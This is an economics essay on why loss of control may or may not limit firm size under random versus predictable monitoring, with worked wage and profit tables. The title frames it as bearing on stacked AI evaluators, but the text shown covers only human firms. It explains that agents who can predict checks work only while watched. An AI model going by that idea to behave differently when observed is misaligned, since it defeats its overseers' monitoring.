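# Limits to firm size in hierarchies with random monitoring, and their counterparts in stacked AI evaluators

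## Firm size, loss of control, and why random checks remove the limit

A hierarchy is an organisation in which everyone except the person at the top answers to a superior. Most large firms are hierarchies. An owner, or a board acting for many owners, directs a few senior managers, who direct other managers, and the chain continues down to the people who make the product or serve the customer. Economists have long suspected that this arrangement limits how large a firm can profitably become, because loss of control grows as the chain gets longer. Loss of control is the gap between what the top of a hierarchy wants done and what the people at the bottom do.

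The suspicion that loss of control limits firm size was hard to prove. In 1967 the American economist Oliver Williamson built a model in which it does. In 1978 Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz worked out why employees might not do what the owner wants, and found that the limit disappears if employees cannot tell when someone is checking on them. Their result is relevant to any chain in which the checkers also need checking, including AI models that judge the work of other AI models.

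### Why economists wanted a limit

Economists began looking for a limit to firm size because fixed costs give the largest firm the lowest average cost. If a firm pays a fixed cost of 1,000 and another 10 for each unit it makes, its average cost is 20 at 100 units and 11 at 1,000 units, and it keeps falling as output grows. The largest firm should therefore end up with the whole market. Piero Sraffa in 1926 and Nicholas Kaldor in 1934 concluded that perfect competition was unrealistic. Textbooks avoid this conclusion by assuming that the cost of an extra unit eventually rises, usually on the grounds that a larger firm is harder to manage. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, remark that nobody had clearly explained why it would be. Alfred Marshall, one of the founders of modern economics, believed that management instead gets cheaper with scale.

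In 1937, Ronald Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He answered that a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs more than buying the same thing on the market. This does not explain why the internal cost should rise with size, and Coase conceded in 1988 that this was still unexplained.

Something seems to limit the size of firms. Canbäck (1997), in *Limits of Firm Size*, collected the American evidence and found no trend towards one big firm. One measure of aggregate industrial concentration rose only from 35 percent in 1947 to 37 percent in 1982. Such figures are consistent with a managerial limit but also with other explanations, so they don't show where the limit comes from.

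Williamson later sharpened the puzzle into a thought experiment, which is central to Holmstrom and Tirole's 1987 survey, *The Theory of the Firm*. Suppose two firms merge, both carry on exactly as before, and the new headquarters intervenes only where doing so is clearly profitable. The merged firm should then do at least as well as the two did apart, and the owner can repeat the merger until no rivals remain. Anyone who believes firm size has a limit must explain why this would fail. Calvo and Wellisz used much the same argument within a single firm.

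### Williamson's model

Two numbers describe the shape of a simple hierarchy. The span of control, s, is the number of direct subordinates each supervisor has. The depth, L, is the number of levels of employees below the owner. If every supervisor has the same span, there are s employees on the first level, s² on the second, and s^L production workers at the bottom. A span of 5 and a depth of 3 give 125 production workers, with 30 managers between them and the owner.

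Managers' salaries alone do not limit the size of a firm. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, recounts Martin Beckmann's 1960 result that administrative cost grows roughly in proportion to firm size, provided spans do not get too small and pay does not rise too steeply between levels. With a span of 5, a firm never needs more than 25 managers per 100 production workers, however many levels it has. A firm ten times larger spends about ten times as much on management, but it also has about ten times the output to cover it.

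So Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, needed something that gets worse with each level of the hierarchy, and he found it in Frederic Bartlett's psychology experiments. Bartlett had asked people to pass stories and drawings along a chain, each person working only from the previous version. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few steps. After eighteen people had redrawn a line drawing of an owl in turn, it had become a recognisable cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

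Williamson argued that the same process runs in both directions in a firm. Reports travel up the chain and instructions travel down it, and each new level adds another chance for distortion. A chief executive who is already fully occupied also cannot absorb news from a new division without giving up some detail about the old ones. Because of these two problems, the owner would lose some control even if all the employees wanted exactly what the owner wanted, and would lose more if they did not.

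He reduced all this to one number, a, the fraction (between 0 and 1) of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. These fractions multiply down the chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90 percent of an instruction survives the first step and 95 percent of that survives the second, so 85.5 percent reaches the worker.

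With the same a at every level, output is (a·s)^L. (Williamson counted the owner as a level, so in his notation the exponent is n − 1.) He also fixed the span and the wage step β, which is the ratio of the wage at one level to the wage at the level below. If P is the revenue from a unit of output after materials, and w is a production worker's wage, then in a tall firm, to a close approximation:

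Profit per production worker = P·a^L − w·s/(s − β)

The second term is the wage bill per production worker, including managers' wages. As Beckmann showed, it does not depend on L, provided the span is larger than the wage step. The first term shrinks with every level, so however high P is, at some depth each production worker brings in less than he and his share of the managers cost. Before that depth, adding a level multiplies the number of profitable workers by s, so it can easily raise total profit. The most profitable firm therefore has a limited number of levels, fewer than would bring it to that depth.

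Suppose a firm has a span of 5, revenue of 10 per unit, and a wage of 5 for every employee at every level, and the owner takes the profit instead of a wage. If each level loses 10 percent, the most profitable depth is four levels, with 625 production workers, and a fifth level would turn the profit into a loss. If each level loses 5 percent, the most profitable depth is eight levels, with 390,625 production workers. Firm size is limited in both cases, but the limit depends heavily on the loss per level, which Williamson assumed and did not derive.

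Rasmusen and Zenger complain that the model directly assumes large firms are inefficient, which makes it useful for studying how many levels a firm should have but poorly suited to explaining the inefficiency. Williamson also tried letting *a* fall as the span grows, on the ground that a supervisor with more subordinates has less time for each. In that version, larger firms have more levels and narrower spans. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, suspects that this result depends on the particular curve Williamson chose, and the model still assumes *a* without explaining what causes it.

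Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that losses need not compound, because effective monitoring could correct errors on the way down and a firm might then grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. They are right about a message that travels down a single chain, but their argument is weaker when a superior can inspect the work directly, because inspection provides evidence that never passed through the chain. Whether control decays with depth then depends on who inspects, how often, and what the people below expect to happen if someone finds them idle.

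### Where the loss of control comes from

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) modeled those questions in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. Williamson had assumed a fixed leakage at each level, but in Calvo and Wellisz's model people choose how hard to work. Mookherjee explains the model step by step.

Every employee, whether supervisor or production worker, chooses the share e of the week that he actually works. Effort is unpleasant, and each additional unit is more unpleasant than the last. A production worker earns the firm P·e. A supervisor produces nothing himself. He spends his working time watching his direct subordinates and divides it equally among them.

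The more supervision time there is per subordinate, the higher the detection probability p, meaning the chance that the firm learns how much a given employee really worked. Supervisors who idle, or who have many people under them, leave each subordinate with a low p. Whatever a supervisor does find, he reports honestly. (Jean Tirole objected in 1986 that a supervisor and his subordinate might agree to hide it.)

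The firm then bases pay on what it observes. If it observes that someone worked 70 percent of the week, it pays him 70 percent of the full wage. If it has no evidence, it presumes that he worked full time and pays him in full.

Under these rules, an employee is paid for the work he did with probability p and gets the full wage w regardless with probability 1 − p. Suppose he cares only about expected money, and effort e costs him c·e²/2. Extra effort raises his expected pay at the rate p·w and his costs at the rate c·e, so he chooses e = p·w/c, or full time (e = 1) if p·w/c exceeds 1. Below full time, halving p halves his effort. Calvo and Wellisz allowed for employees who dislike risk, which complicates the effect of the wage, but effort still rises with p. The firm must also leave him at least as well off as he would be in another job.

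Suppose an owner does all the supervising herself and has one working week to divide among her workers. With few workers, she can watch each closely. As she hires more, p falls and they slack off, but she still has to pay each of them enough to turn up. Effort eventually goes to zero while the wage bill keeps growing, so there is a best number of workers, beyond which hiring hurts the firm. The owner's time therefore limits the firm's size. The older explanation of managerial limits, which Rasmusen and Zenger summarise as the idea that a firm can have only one chief executive, describes this firm well.

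### Copying the owner's arrangement

Hiring supervisors gets around the owner's limit. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the later debate is about which of those lines to change.

Let n be the number of workers the owner would choose when supervising alone, e the share of the week each of them then works, and W the expected pay of each. Her profit is

π = n·(P·e − W)

Next, she turns all n workers into supervisors and gives each one a team of production workers on the original wage terms. A supervisor works only the share e of his week, so he can monitor e·n people as closely as the owner monitored n. Each person in his team faces the same detection probability and wage as the original workers did, and so also chooses to work the share e. The owner still monitors the supervisors on unchanged terms, so they keep working the share e as well.

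Count what one such conversion does to profit. The owner loses P·e, the revenue that the new supervisor used to bring in as a worker. His pay does not change. His team of e·n people brings in P·e each and costs W each, which comes to e·n·(P·e − W), or simply e·π. The net gain is

e·π − e·P = e·(π − P)

This is positive whenever π is greater than P, which is what the owner would earn if she stopped supervising and spent the whole week producing. Supervising a first team must therefore earn her more than producing would, or there is no reason to have a firm. If that condition holds, adding the next level is profitable for the same reason.

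The owner can repeat this step by making the people at the bottom supervisors with teams of their own, and each conversion adds the same e·(π − P). The condition also guarantees that e·n is greater than 1, because a team of one or fewer could never cover the revenue given up. Each level is therefore larger than the one above it, and the total gain grows without bound as levels are added. The owner still watches the same n people, however large the firm becomes.

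Control slips in this model too, but the loss does not compound as it does in Williamson's. Everyone, including supervisors, idles for the share 1 − e of the week. When a supervisor idles, the firm gives him a smaller team, but it does not get less work out of each person in that team. The firm therefore needs some extra supervisors, in proportion to the number of people it employs. In Williamson's model, a tenth lost at one level reduces everything below it by a tenth. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, later combined the two approaches by making managers' effort a multiplier on output.

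### When employees know the timing of the checks

The argument depends heavily on random monitoring, meaning that employees cannot foresee when they will be checked. A worker who might be watched at any time has a reason to work all week, even if the supervisor watches him for only a fifth of it. One hour of supervision therefore motivates several hours of work.

Calvo and Wellisz also examined the opposite case, in which employees know exactly when a supervisor is watching and work only then. To get twenty hours of work from each of 100 people, the firm needs 2,000 hours of watching. The supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so the level above must supply 2,000 hours as well, and so on up to the owner, who must supply 2,000 hours herself. An owner who works forty hours a week can therefore get twenty hours of work from each of two employees at most, no matter how many levels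 of supervisors she adds.

So loss of control can limit a firm's size when employees can predict the checks. Calvo and Wellisz presented their finding as showing that the limit depends on the nature of supervision. The case with a limit is less robust than the case without one, though. Mookherjee points out that the limit disappears once there is some scope for checks that employees cannot predict. The checks need not be perfectly random. It is enough that one supervisor working part of the week can keep more than one subordinate working for that same part, at a wage that leaves the owner better off than working alone. Complete predictability is a demanding assumption, and a firm that suffered from it could fix the problem by varying its timetable.

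### A worked example

The arithmetic is simple if effort is all or nothing. *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies* (Chen and Suen, 2017) states this version of the model compactly, and Holmstrom and Tirole have a similar one. An employee either works and bears an effort cost ψ, measured in money, or shirks and bears none. If his supervisor catches him shirking, he loses his whole wage.

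That is also the most he can lose. Under this rule, which economists call limited liability, the firm can withhold an employee's pay but cannot fine him beyond it. Without this limit, a firm could threaten a shirker with the loss of 1,000 for avoiding an effort worth 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a check would then keep him working, and supervision would be almost free.

Under limited liability, the wage must be high enough that the risk of losing it deters shirking. Such a wage is called an efficiency wage. An employee who works gets w − ψ, while one who shirks keeps his wage with probability 1 − p and so expects (1 − p)·w. He works if w − ψ ≥ (1 − p)·w, which simplifies to p·w ≥ ψ. The lowest efficiency wage is therefore ψ/p.

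Suppose a supervisor with s subordinates checks one at random, so the probability of detecting a shirker is p = 1/s. With a span of 5 and an effort cost of 1, p is 1/5 and the wage is 5. An employee who works keeps 5 − 1 = 4. One who shirks has a four-in-five chance of keeping 5, which is also worth 4 on average, and the model assumes that he works when the two are equal. If his alternatives were worth nothing, he would have taken the job and done the work for a wage of 1. The other 4 is rent, or pay above the least he would accept, and the firm pays it because it checks him only one time in five.

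Every employee at every level gets s·ψ, and there are s + s² + … + s^L employees. Adding up the wages and dividing by the s^L production workers gives

Wage cost per production worker = ψ·s²/(s − 1)·(1 − s^(−L))

The final bracket approaches 1 as the firm gets taller. At a span of 5, the cost starts at 5 for a single level and rises towards 25/4, or 6.25, without reaching it. The table assumes each production worker brings in 10. It compares the resulting profits with those of a firm that has the same wages and spans but also loses 10 percent of output at each level, as in Williamson's model.

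| Depth | Production workers | All employees | Wage cost per production worker | Profit, random checks | Profit, 10 percent lost per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.000 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 6.000 | 100 | 53 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 | 6.200 | 475 | 136 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 | 6.240 | 2,350 | 201 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 | 6.248 | 11,725 | −1,072 |

The condition from the proof holds easily, because the owner earns 25 by supervising five workers and would earn 10 by producing alone. With random checks and no leakage, profit is 3.75 per production worker plus a constant 6.25, so each further level raises it nearly fivefold.

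Announced checks would ruin this firm. If all five subordinates know whom the supervisor is watching, only that one works. At a depth of 2, only one of the five supervisors works at any moment, and he keeps only one of his five workers busy. The 25 production workers then bring in a total of 10, as much as one person would. Adding levels would increase the payroll without raising that total.

The copying scheme gives only a lower bound on the owner's profit. At a depth of 2, she could take on 12 supervisors instead of 5. Each runs a team that brings in 25 before his own wage is paid, and with 12 of them to watch, she must offer each a wage of 12. Her profit is 12 × (25 − 12) = 156, against 100 under copying. Holmstrom and Tirole let the owner choose every span and found that the best firm size is either one person or infinity. With an effort cost of 1, the owner works alone if revenue per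 worker is below 4 and expands without limit if it is above 4. They call this result "not very satisfactory" and add that it is very sensitive to how one describes the technology of supervision.

The example also assumes that the ten-thousandth worker brings in as much as the first. Chen and Suen allow for output that grows more slowly than the workforce. Such a firm may well stop growing, but it would do so because extra workers contribute less, not because of problems in its chain of command.

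Not everyone accepts the result. Camacho and White's *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (1981) is a four-page comment on it, published in the same journal as the original. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn write in a footnote that this comment refutes the theory mathematically, but they do not set out the refutation. Mookherjee's version of the copying argument is short enough to check by hand, and it does follow from its assumptions. Mookherjee wrote after the comment appeared, as did Holmstrom and Tirole, and both works present the absence of an interior limit as what the model implies. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's charge that the theory holds only under "brave additional assumptions" is more interesting. Two such assumptions are that supervisors are honest and that the probability of detection is the same at every level.

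However, the table already accounts for some of the obvious candidates for restoring the limit. Effort is costly to everyone in this firm, and employees work only because the firm pays them five times what the effort costs them. Every supervisor would shirk if unsupervised, so each one is supervised. The wage cost of 6.25 per production worker includes all of this. Pointing out that managers need incentives and supervision too therefore doesn't restore the limit unless it changes the arithmetic. An assumption that restores the limit has to make the wage cost per production worker keep rising with depth until it passes 10, or make the revenue per production worker fall until it no longer covers the cost.

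## Wages that rise up the hierarchy

The firm in the worked example pays everyone 5, but real firms pay managers more than workers, and senior managers more than junior ones. If pay rises fast enough from level to level, the people at the top could cost more than the output below them can cover. The firm's size would then be limited even though random monitoring succeeds and every employee works. There is always such a limit if the ratio of each level's wage to the wage one level below is at least the span of control. If the ratio is smaller, there is a limit only if production workers bring in too little.

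### What limited liability adds to the wage

The efficiency wage of ψ/p came from comparing what an employee gets by working with what he expects from shirking. To see how much of that wage is due to limited liability, suppose the firm could also fine a shirker an amount F, on top of withholding his pay. An employee who works still gets w − ψ. One who shirks keeps w with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, so he expects (1 − p)·w − p·F. He works if w − ψ is at least that much, which simplifies to

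w ≥ ψ/p − F

Each unit of fine therefore lowers the wage the firm must pay by one unit. In the standard example, the wage is 5 with no fine, 3 with a fine of 2, and 1 with a fine of 4. The wage cannot go below 1, because nobody would take a job that pays too little to make up for the effort.

With a span of 5 and equal pay at every level, the wage cost per production worker cannot exceed 5/4 of the wage. This limit is 6.25 under limited liability and 1.25 if the firm can fine a shirker 4 or more. Limited liability makes this firm five times as expensive to run, but the cost per production worker stays bounded, as it does with anything else that raises everyone's pay equally. If employees had other jobs worth 6 to them, the firm would have to pay 7, and the limit would be 8.75.

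Limited liability explains why the firm needs supervisors. Because it rules out large fines, the owner has to check more often or pay more, and that choice shapes the rest of the pay scale.

### Why identical employees may earn more higher up

An owner with two levels of employees does better with 12 supervisors at a wage of 12 than with 5 supervisors at a wage of 5. The workers still earn 5. Supervisors and workers in this model are equally able and their jobs are equally unpleasant, yet the supervisors earn 2.4 times as much. Calvo and Wellisz offered this in 1978 as a reason firms might pay essentially identical employees according to rank.

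The difference comes from how much each person brings in for his supervisor. A worker brings in 10. A supervisor brings in 25, the profit on his team before his own wage. If each subordinate brings in V and the effort cost is 1, a boss with n subordinates must pay each of them n and earns n·(V − n). This is largest when n is half of V, so the supervisor takes on 5 workers and the owner 12 supervisors. With a third level, each person directly under the owner would bring in 156, and she would take on 78 of them at a wage of 78 each. A boss whose subordinates are more valuable earns the most by taking on more of them and supervising each less closely, but must then pay each one more to keep working when unobserved.

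A worker paid 5 would take a supervisor's job at 8, but the owner would turn him down because she checks a supervisor only one time in twelve, and at that wage he would shirk. Chen (2014), in *Management Quality, Firm Organization and International Trade*, works out the effect on the labour market. Since wages cannot fall to bring the number of applicants down to the number of jobs, people apply for the better jobs until the lower chance of getting one cancels out the higher pay. If work elsewhere leaves a person 1 better off, each supervisor's job, worth 11 after effort, will draw 11 applicants, and each worker's job, worth 4, will draw 4. Some of the applicants end up unemployed.

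In *Hierarchy, Ability, and Income Distribution* (1979), Calvo and Wellisz considered workers who differ in ability. They found that firms put abler people higher up, and that pay rises with rank even after adjusting for ability. Both effects raise pay at the top, which helps explain why a few people earn so much more than the rest.

Ability is worth more near the top of a hierarchy. In the standard example, someone can do two people's work in a week at no extra effort. As a production worker, he brings in an extra 10. As a supervisor, he can check two people at random instead of one, so he can run a second team of five, worth 25, at the same detection probability. One level higher, he could run a second team of five supervisors, each worth 20 after subtracting that supervisor's wage, for a gain of 100, so firms will compete hardest for him at the top.

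Paying for ability does not necessarily make the hierarchy more expensive. An able supervisor who earns 10 and manages ten workers costs 1 per worker, the same as an ordinary one who earns 5 and manages five. The cost per production worker rises only when pay grows faster than the number of people a manager can supervise.

Calvo and Wellisz also found that a minimum wage for production workers, up to a point, leads the firm to hire more and better workers, and fewer, less able and worse-paid supervisors. This narrows the gap between workers' and supervisors' pay. The firm hires fewer supervisors because higher pay can substitute for supervision. A worker who stands to lose 10 instead of 5 needs only half as many checks, so one supervisor can look after twice as many workers.

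### How steep is too steep

Suppose now that every promotion multiplies pay by the same wage step β, whatever the reason. Production workers earn w. Managers k levels above them earn w·β^k, and there is one such manager for every s^k workers. Adding up the levels gives

Wage cost per production worker = w·(1 + β/s + (β/s)² + … + (β/s)^(L−1))

If the wage step β is smaller than the span s, each level costs less in total than the one below, and the sum approaches a ceiling of w·s/(s − β) however tall the firm becomes. The firm can grow without limit if production workers bring in more than this ceiling, but has a best size if they bring in less.

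If the wage step equals the span, every level costs as much as the production workers. If the step is larger, each level costs more than the one below. In both cases, total wages per production worker grow without limit as levels are added, so the firm has a best size no matter how much its workers bring in. The table applies this to a span of 5 and a production wage of 5.

| Wage step | Ceiling on cost per production worker | Best depth if each brings in 10 | Best depth if each brings in 40 |
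|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 8.33 | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 12.50 | 2 | no limit |
| 5 | none | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | none | 1 | 5 |

With revenue of 10 per production worker and a wage step of 3, the cost per production worker is 5 at a depth of one, 8 at two and 9.8 at three. Profit rises from 25 to 50, then falls back to 25, and a fourth level brings a loss of 550. If revenue is 40, the same pay scale does not limit firm size, because the cost per production worker never exceeds 12.50.

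At a revenue of 40, a wage step of 5 does limit the firm's size, but only at a depth of seven, with 78,125 production workers. The five managers directly under the owner then earn 78,125 each, or 390,625 together, which equals the owner's profit. An eighth level would reduce that profit to zero.

This limit can be too high to constrain real firms. When the wage step equals the span, each further level adds 5 to the cost per production worker, so a small increase in revenue per worker allows another level and five times as many people. At a revenue of 100 per worker, the best depth is 19 levels, which implies about 19 trillion production workers, roughly two thousand times the world's population. The model can explain actual firm sizes only if the wage step is well above the span or revenue per worker is close to the wage.

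In Williamson's model, any limit on the size of a sufficiently productive firm comes from the output lost at each level. His formula for the best number of levels, which Mookherjee reproduces, contains the logarithm of s/(s − β). This is defined only when the wage step β is smaller than the span s, so Williamson assumed a pay scale that could not by itself stop such a firm from growing. Mookherjee describes much of the later work on hierarchies as an attempt to explain the lost output and the wage step together, and judges that nobody has fully succeeded.

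### How steeply pay rises in practice

Beckmann's result that administrative cost grows roughly in proportion to the firm rests on the same comparison, because he assumed a minimum span and a maximum wage step. If every manager has at least 4 subordinates and no promotion more than doubles pay, the ceiling on total wages per production worker is 4/(4 − 2), or twice the production wage, so managers as a group never cost more than the workers do. His conclusion holds within those bounds for any firm whose workers bring in more than twice their wage, but it can fail outside them.

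Counting managers does not show whether their cost per worker will level off or keep rising as a firm adds levels, because firms with identical organisation charts can have different wage steps. *Administrative efficiency* (2021), a chapter of the book *Organization in the Economic Firm*, covers two of Beckmann's measures, the number of administrators per other employee and their hourly cost per other employee. With a span of 5, a tall firm has about one manager for every four workers, whatever it pays them. The managers' cost per worker approaches 3.33 if the wage step is 2, but rises by 5 with every level if the wage step is 5.

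Wage steps are hard to measure because firms define their levels differently. It is easier to measure how a manager's pay varies with the number of people under him. Suppose pay is proportional to the size of his unit raised to a power γ. Then a 1 percent larger unit raises pay by about γ percent, and γ is the elasticity of pay with respect to unit size. Each promotion multiplies the size of his unit by the span s and his pay by s^γ, which is the wage step. The wage step is smaller than the span exactly when γ is below 1, meaning that a manager with twice as many people earns less than twice as much.

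Goubko and Mishin find the same threshold in a fuller model. Their owner learns exactly how hard each manager works and pays him just enough to cover his cost of effort, so there are no rents. A 1 percent increase in the size of a unit raises its manager's workload by λ percent, and a 1 percent increase in his workload raises his cost of effort by ε percent. They expect λ to be low in firms with standardised information, where the problems of a big unit become routine. In the best hierarchy, pay follows a power law in unit size, and the exponent is above 1 when λ times ε is above 1, and below 1 when it is below. When the value of the firm's output rises in proportion to its workforce, profit peaks at some firm size if the exponent is above 1, and growth may be unlimited if it is below.

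They put the actual exponent between 0.2 and 0.4, which they attribute to empirical work on managers' pay without citing a particular study, and real spans between 4 and 10. At a span of 5, their range of exponents implies wage steps of 1.4 to 1.9 and a ceiling of 6.9 to 8.1 in the standard example. A firm whose workers bring in 10 each could still grow without limit, as it could with any exponent up to about 0.57.

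Goubko and Mishin write that reasonable parameter values allow both a limit and no limit. However, they estimate λ at between 0.05 and 0.25 and ε at between 1.15 and 1.60, so their product, λε, is at most 0.4. It would have to more than double before pay alone could stop a firm from growing, whatever the price.

The range is old and loosely sourced, and it may suffer from selection bias. If pay in some industry rose as fast as unit size, firms there would have few levels, so a study of tall firms would include hardly any of them. We should therefore expect low elasticities among existing large firms even if steep pay had kept other firms small.

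Income statistics offer another way to estimate the elasticity γ. Economists have long modelled pay as rising by a fixed ratio at each rank, an idea that *Redistributing Income Through Hierarchy* (Fix, 2021) credits to Herbert Simon and Harold Lydall. Each step up multiplies pay by β and divides the number of people by s. High incomes then follow a power law, in which the share of people who earn more than x is proportional to x^(−1/γ). Elasticities of 0.2 to 0.4 correspond to exponents 1/γ between 5 and 2.5. An exponent of 1 or less would mean that average pay grows without limit as the hierarchy gets taller, which is equivalent to the cost test.

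Fix finds that top incomes roughly follow a power law, and that redistribution between rich and poor changes its exponent. If hierarchy causes this pattern, γ changes over time, and an estimate from one decade may not hold in the next. But national figures mix small firms with large ones and include income unrelated to rank, so they give at best a rough idea of pay inside a single firm.

### What a firm would choose for itself

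So far the wage step has been taken as given, but Chen lets the firm choose its spans, its number of levels and therefore its wages. A supervisor with x subordinates catches a shirker with probability 1/(b·x), where b measures how badly the firm monitors. Weak management practices raise b, and so do labour laws that make shirkers hard to dismiss. The efficiency wage is then ψ·b·x, so it rises in proportion to the span. In support, Chen cites work by Rebitzer and by Groshen and Krueger, which found that employees under closer supervision earn less.

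A firm that minimises its wage bill always chooses a wage step, β, equal to half the span, s. An extra supervisor costs the firm twice his own wage, because it has to pay him and also pay his peers a little more, now that their boss has one more person to watch. In return, the teams below get smaller and their members need less pay, which saves as much as the wages of one whole team. The firm keeps hiring supervisors until the cost equals the saving. Two supervisors' wages then equal s subordinates' wages, so β is s/2.

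Each level then costs half as much as the one below it, so the managers together never cost more than the workers. For spans between 4 and 10, the rule implies an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, which is higher than the range Goubko and Mishin give but still below 1. So the firm's own cost-cutting cannot produce pay that rises too steeply for the firm to grow. Something else would have to force such pay on the firm, such as jobs that become five times as burdensome with every promotion, or the need to pay supervisors enough to refuse bribes.

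In Chen's model, expansion raises wages as long as the number of levels stays the same. A firm with an effort cost of 1, b equal to 1, 32 workers and 8 supervisors pays its workers 4 and its supervisors 8. If it grows to 108 workers on two levels, its cheapest arrangement has 18 supervisors. The workers then earn 6 and the supervisors 18, so the wage step rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3.

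Adding a level has the opposite effect, as these three ways of organising the same 32 workers show.

| Senior managers | Supervisors | Workers | Wages, from the top down | Total wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 8, 4 | 192 |
| 4 | 12 | 32 | 4, 3, 2.67 | 137 |

In the last row, the firm employs eight more people than in the second row but spends 55 less. The new level means the owner watches 4 people instead of 8, and narrower spans reduce the wages of everyone who was already there. Supervisors' pay falls the most, from 8 to 3.

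Chen compares these predictions with a study of French firms by Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg. Among firms with the same number of layers, larger ones paid more at every layer and had wider wage gaps between layers. When a firm grew by adding a layer, wages in its existing layers fell and the gaps between them narrowed. Chen also cites work by Guadalupe and Wulf, who found that American firms under pressure from Canadian imports removed layers and made more use of incentive pay. The evidence fits the model well, but it cannot show that monitoring was the cause.

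None of this limits the firm's size. The ceiling on the wage cost in the worked example, ψ·s²/(s − 1), is lowest at a span of 2, where it equals four times the effort cost. If Chen's firm is free to add levels, it can always keep its average wage cost at or below b times that amount. The narrow spans are a weakness of the model, since few real managers have only two subordinates. They arise because the model's employees cost nothing beyond the wage that stops them shirking.

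Demand fixes the size of Chen's firm. Each firm sells its own variety of a product and must cut the price to sell more. Suppose it can sell q units at a price of 800/√q. Its revenue is then 800·√q, and one more unit adds 400/√q to revenue. If extra units cost about 4 each in wages, the firm stops at 10,000 units. If b doubles and extra units cost about 8 each, it stops at 2,500. Poor monitoring makes the firm much smaller, but only because its customers will not buy as much at the higher price. If the price were constant and above the cost of labour, the firm would keep growing at either level of b.

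Chen's estimates for the American economy suggest that this effect is large. In the model, improving the ability to monitor and motivate employees by 22 percent raises average employment per firm by 72 percent. Most of the benefit goes to firms with many levels, whose average costs rise more slowly with output, and the smallest firms close. In the published account of this work, *Management Quality and Firm Hierarchy in Industry Equilibrium*, Chen (2017) adds that these effects disappear if every firm has the same number of levels.

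Falling demand limits how much of one product a firm can sell, but doesn't explain why the firm would stop at one product. An owner who has saturated one market could buy another firm and leave its pay scale and supervisors unchanged. If she monitors the heads of the two firms at random, she has to pay each of them twice the effort cost, which is trivial for a firm of any size.

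## Costly supervision by supervisors who are themselves supervised

Every supervisor in the standard example is himself supervised, but the example assumes that supervising takes no more effort than producing, and that a boss who checks on a supervisor can tell at once whether he is supervising. Without these assumptions, one might expect the cost of supervising the supervisors to stop the firm from growing.

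### An old question and an old answer

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, asked, "But who will monitor the monitor?" Their example was two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. The weight loaded in a day does not show how much each man lifted, so either can ease off partly at the other's expense. A third man can specialise in watching them, but he can ease off too. Competition for his job helps only a little, because a replacement would have the same reason to shirk.

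One way to discourage a monitor from shirking is to let him keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. If his laziness then costs the team $10, he loses that $10 himself. Economists call him the residual claimant, and in a simple firm he is the owner.

Letting the owner keep the profit addresses the incentive problem at the top of a hierarchy but not in the middle, where her supervisors are still ordinary employees. She could let each supervisor keep his own team's profit in return for a fixed fee, but he would then be running something close to his own business, and under limited liability he could avoid bearing the losses.

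Leonid Hurwicz suggested arranging the chain of monitors in a circle, so that B monitors A, C monitors B, and A monitors C. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that this would work, because people who have power over their own monitors can easily strike deals with them. In any case, a firm with many layers needs a method that works for thousands of supervisors who own no share of the firm.

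### What supervision costs

Suppose a supervisor's effort cost is c and a worker's is still ψ. The efficiency wage is still the span s times the effort cost, so the firm pays a supervisor s·c and a worker s·ψ.

Adding a level turns all s^L production workers into supervisors and puts a new team of s workers under each. The number of production workers rises by (s − 1)·s^L, and each earns the firm P − s·ψ. The firm also has s^L more supervisors to pay. Therefore

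Change in profit = s^L·[(s − 1)(P − s·ψ) − s·c]

The depth L appears only in the factor outside the brackets, which is always positive, so whether adding a level of supervisors is profitable doesn't depend on how many levels the firm already has. In the standard example, the bracket equals 20 − 5c, which is positive when c is below 4. A team earns the firm 25 before its supervisor's wage, and the supervisor would earn the firm 5 as a worker, so promoting him is profitable if his new wage is below 20.

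| Depth | Profit if c = 1 | c = 3.9 | c = 4 | c = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 27.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 475 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 2,350 | 102.5 | 25 | −52.5 |
| 5 | 11,725 | 415 | 25 | −365 |

If c is below 4, the firm grows without limit, though growth starts slowly at 3.9. If c is above 4, the owner hires no supervisors and watches five workers herself. No value of c makes three levels better than both two and four. When supervising and producing are equally hard, the bracket reduces to the owner's profit from supervising one team minus P, which is the condition in Calvo and Wellisz's copying argument.

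The threshold of 4 depends on the fixed span. If supervising costs 5 and the owner can choose every span, she hires two supervisors at a wage of 10 each and earns 2 × (25 − 10) = 30, more than the 25 she earns without them. With another level, each person directly under her brings in 30, so she hires three at 15 each and earns 45. One more level raises her earnings to 100. Flexible spans raise the threshold to 6.25, but it is still true that every added level raises her profit below the threshold and none does above it.

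Supervision would limit the firm to some intermediate depth only if it got harder with each level, and fast enough to make the pay scale too steep. It isn't obvious why checking five managers should take so much more effort than checking five workers, though it may well be harder to tell whether the managers are doing their jobs.

### Judging supervisors by their teams

A boss can't easily tell by watching a supervisor whether he is studying his team's work, but he can look at what the team produces. Datta's survey *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996) describes the reasoning: if a supervisor has done his job, the people below him should have worked, and production should be reasonably good.

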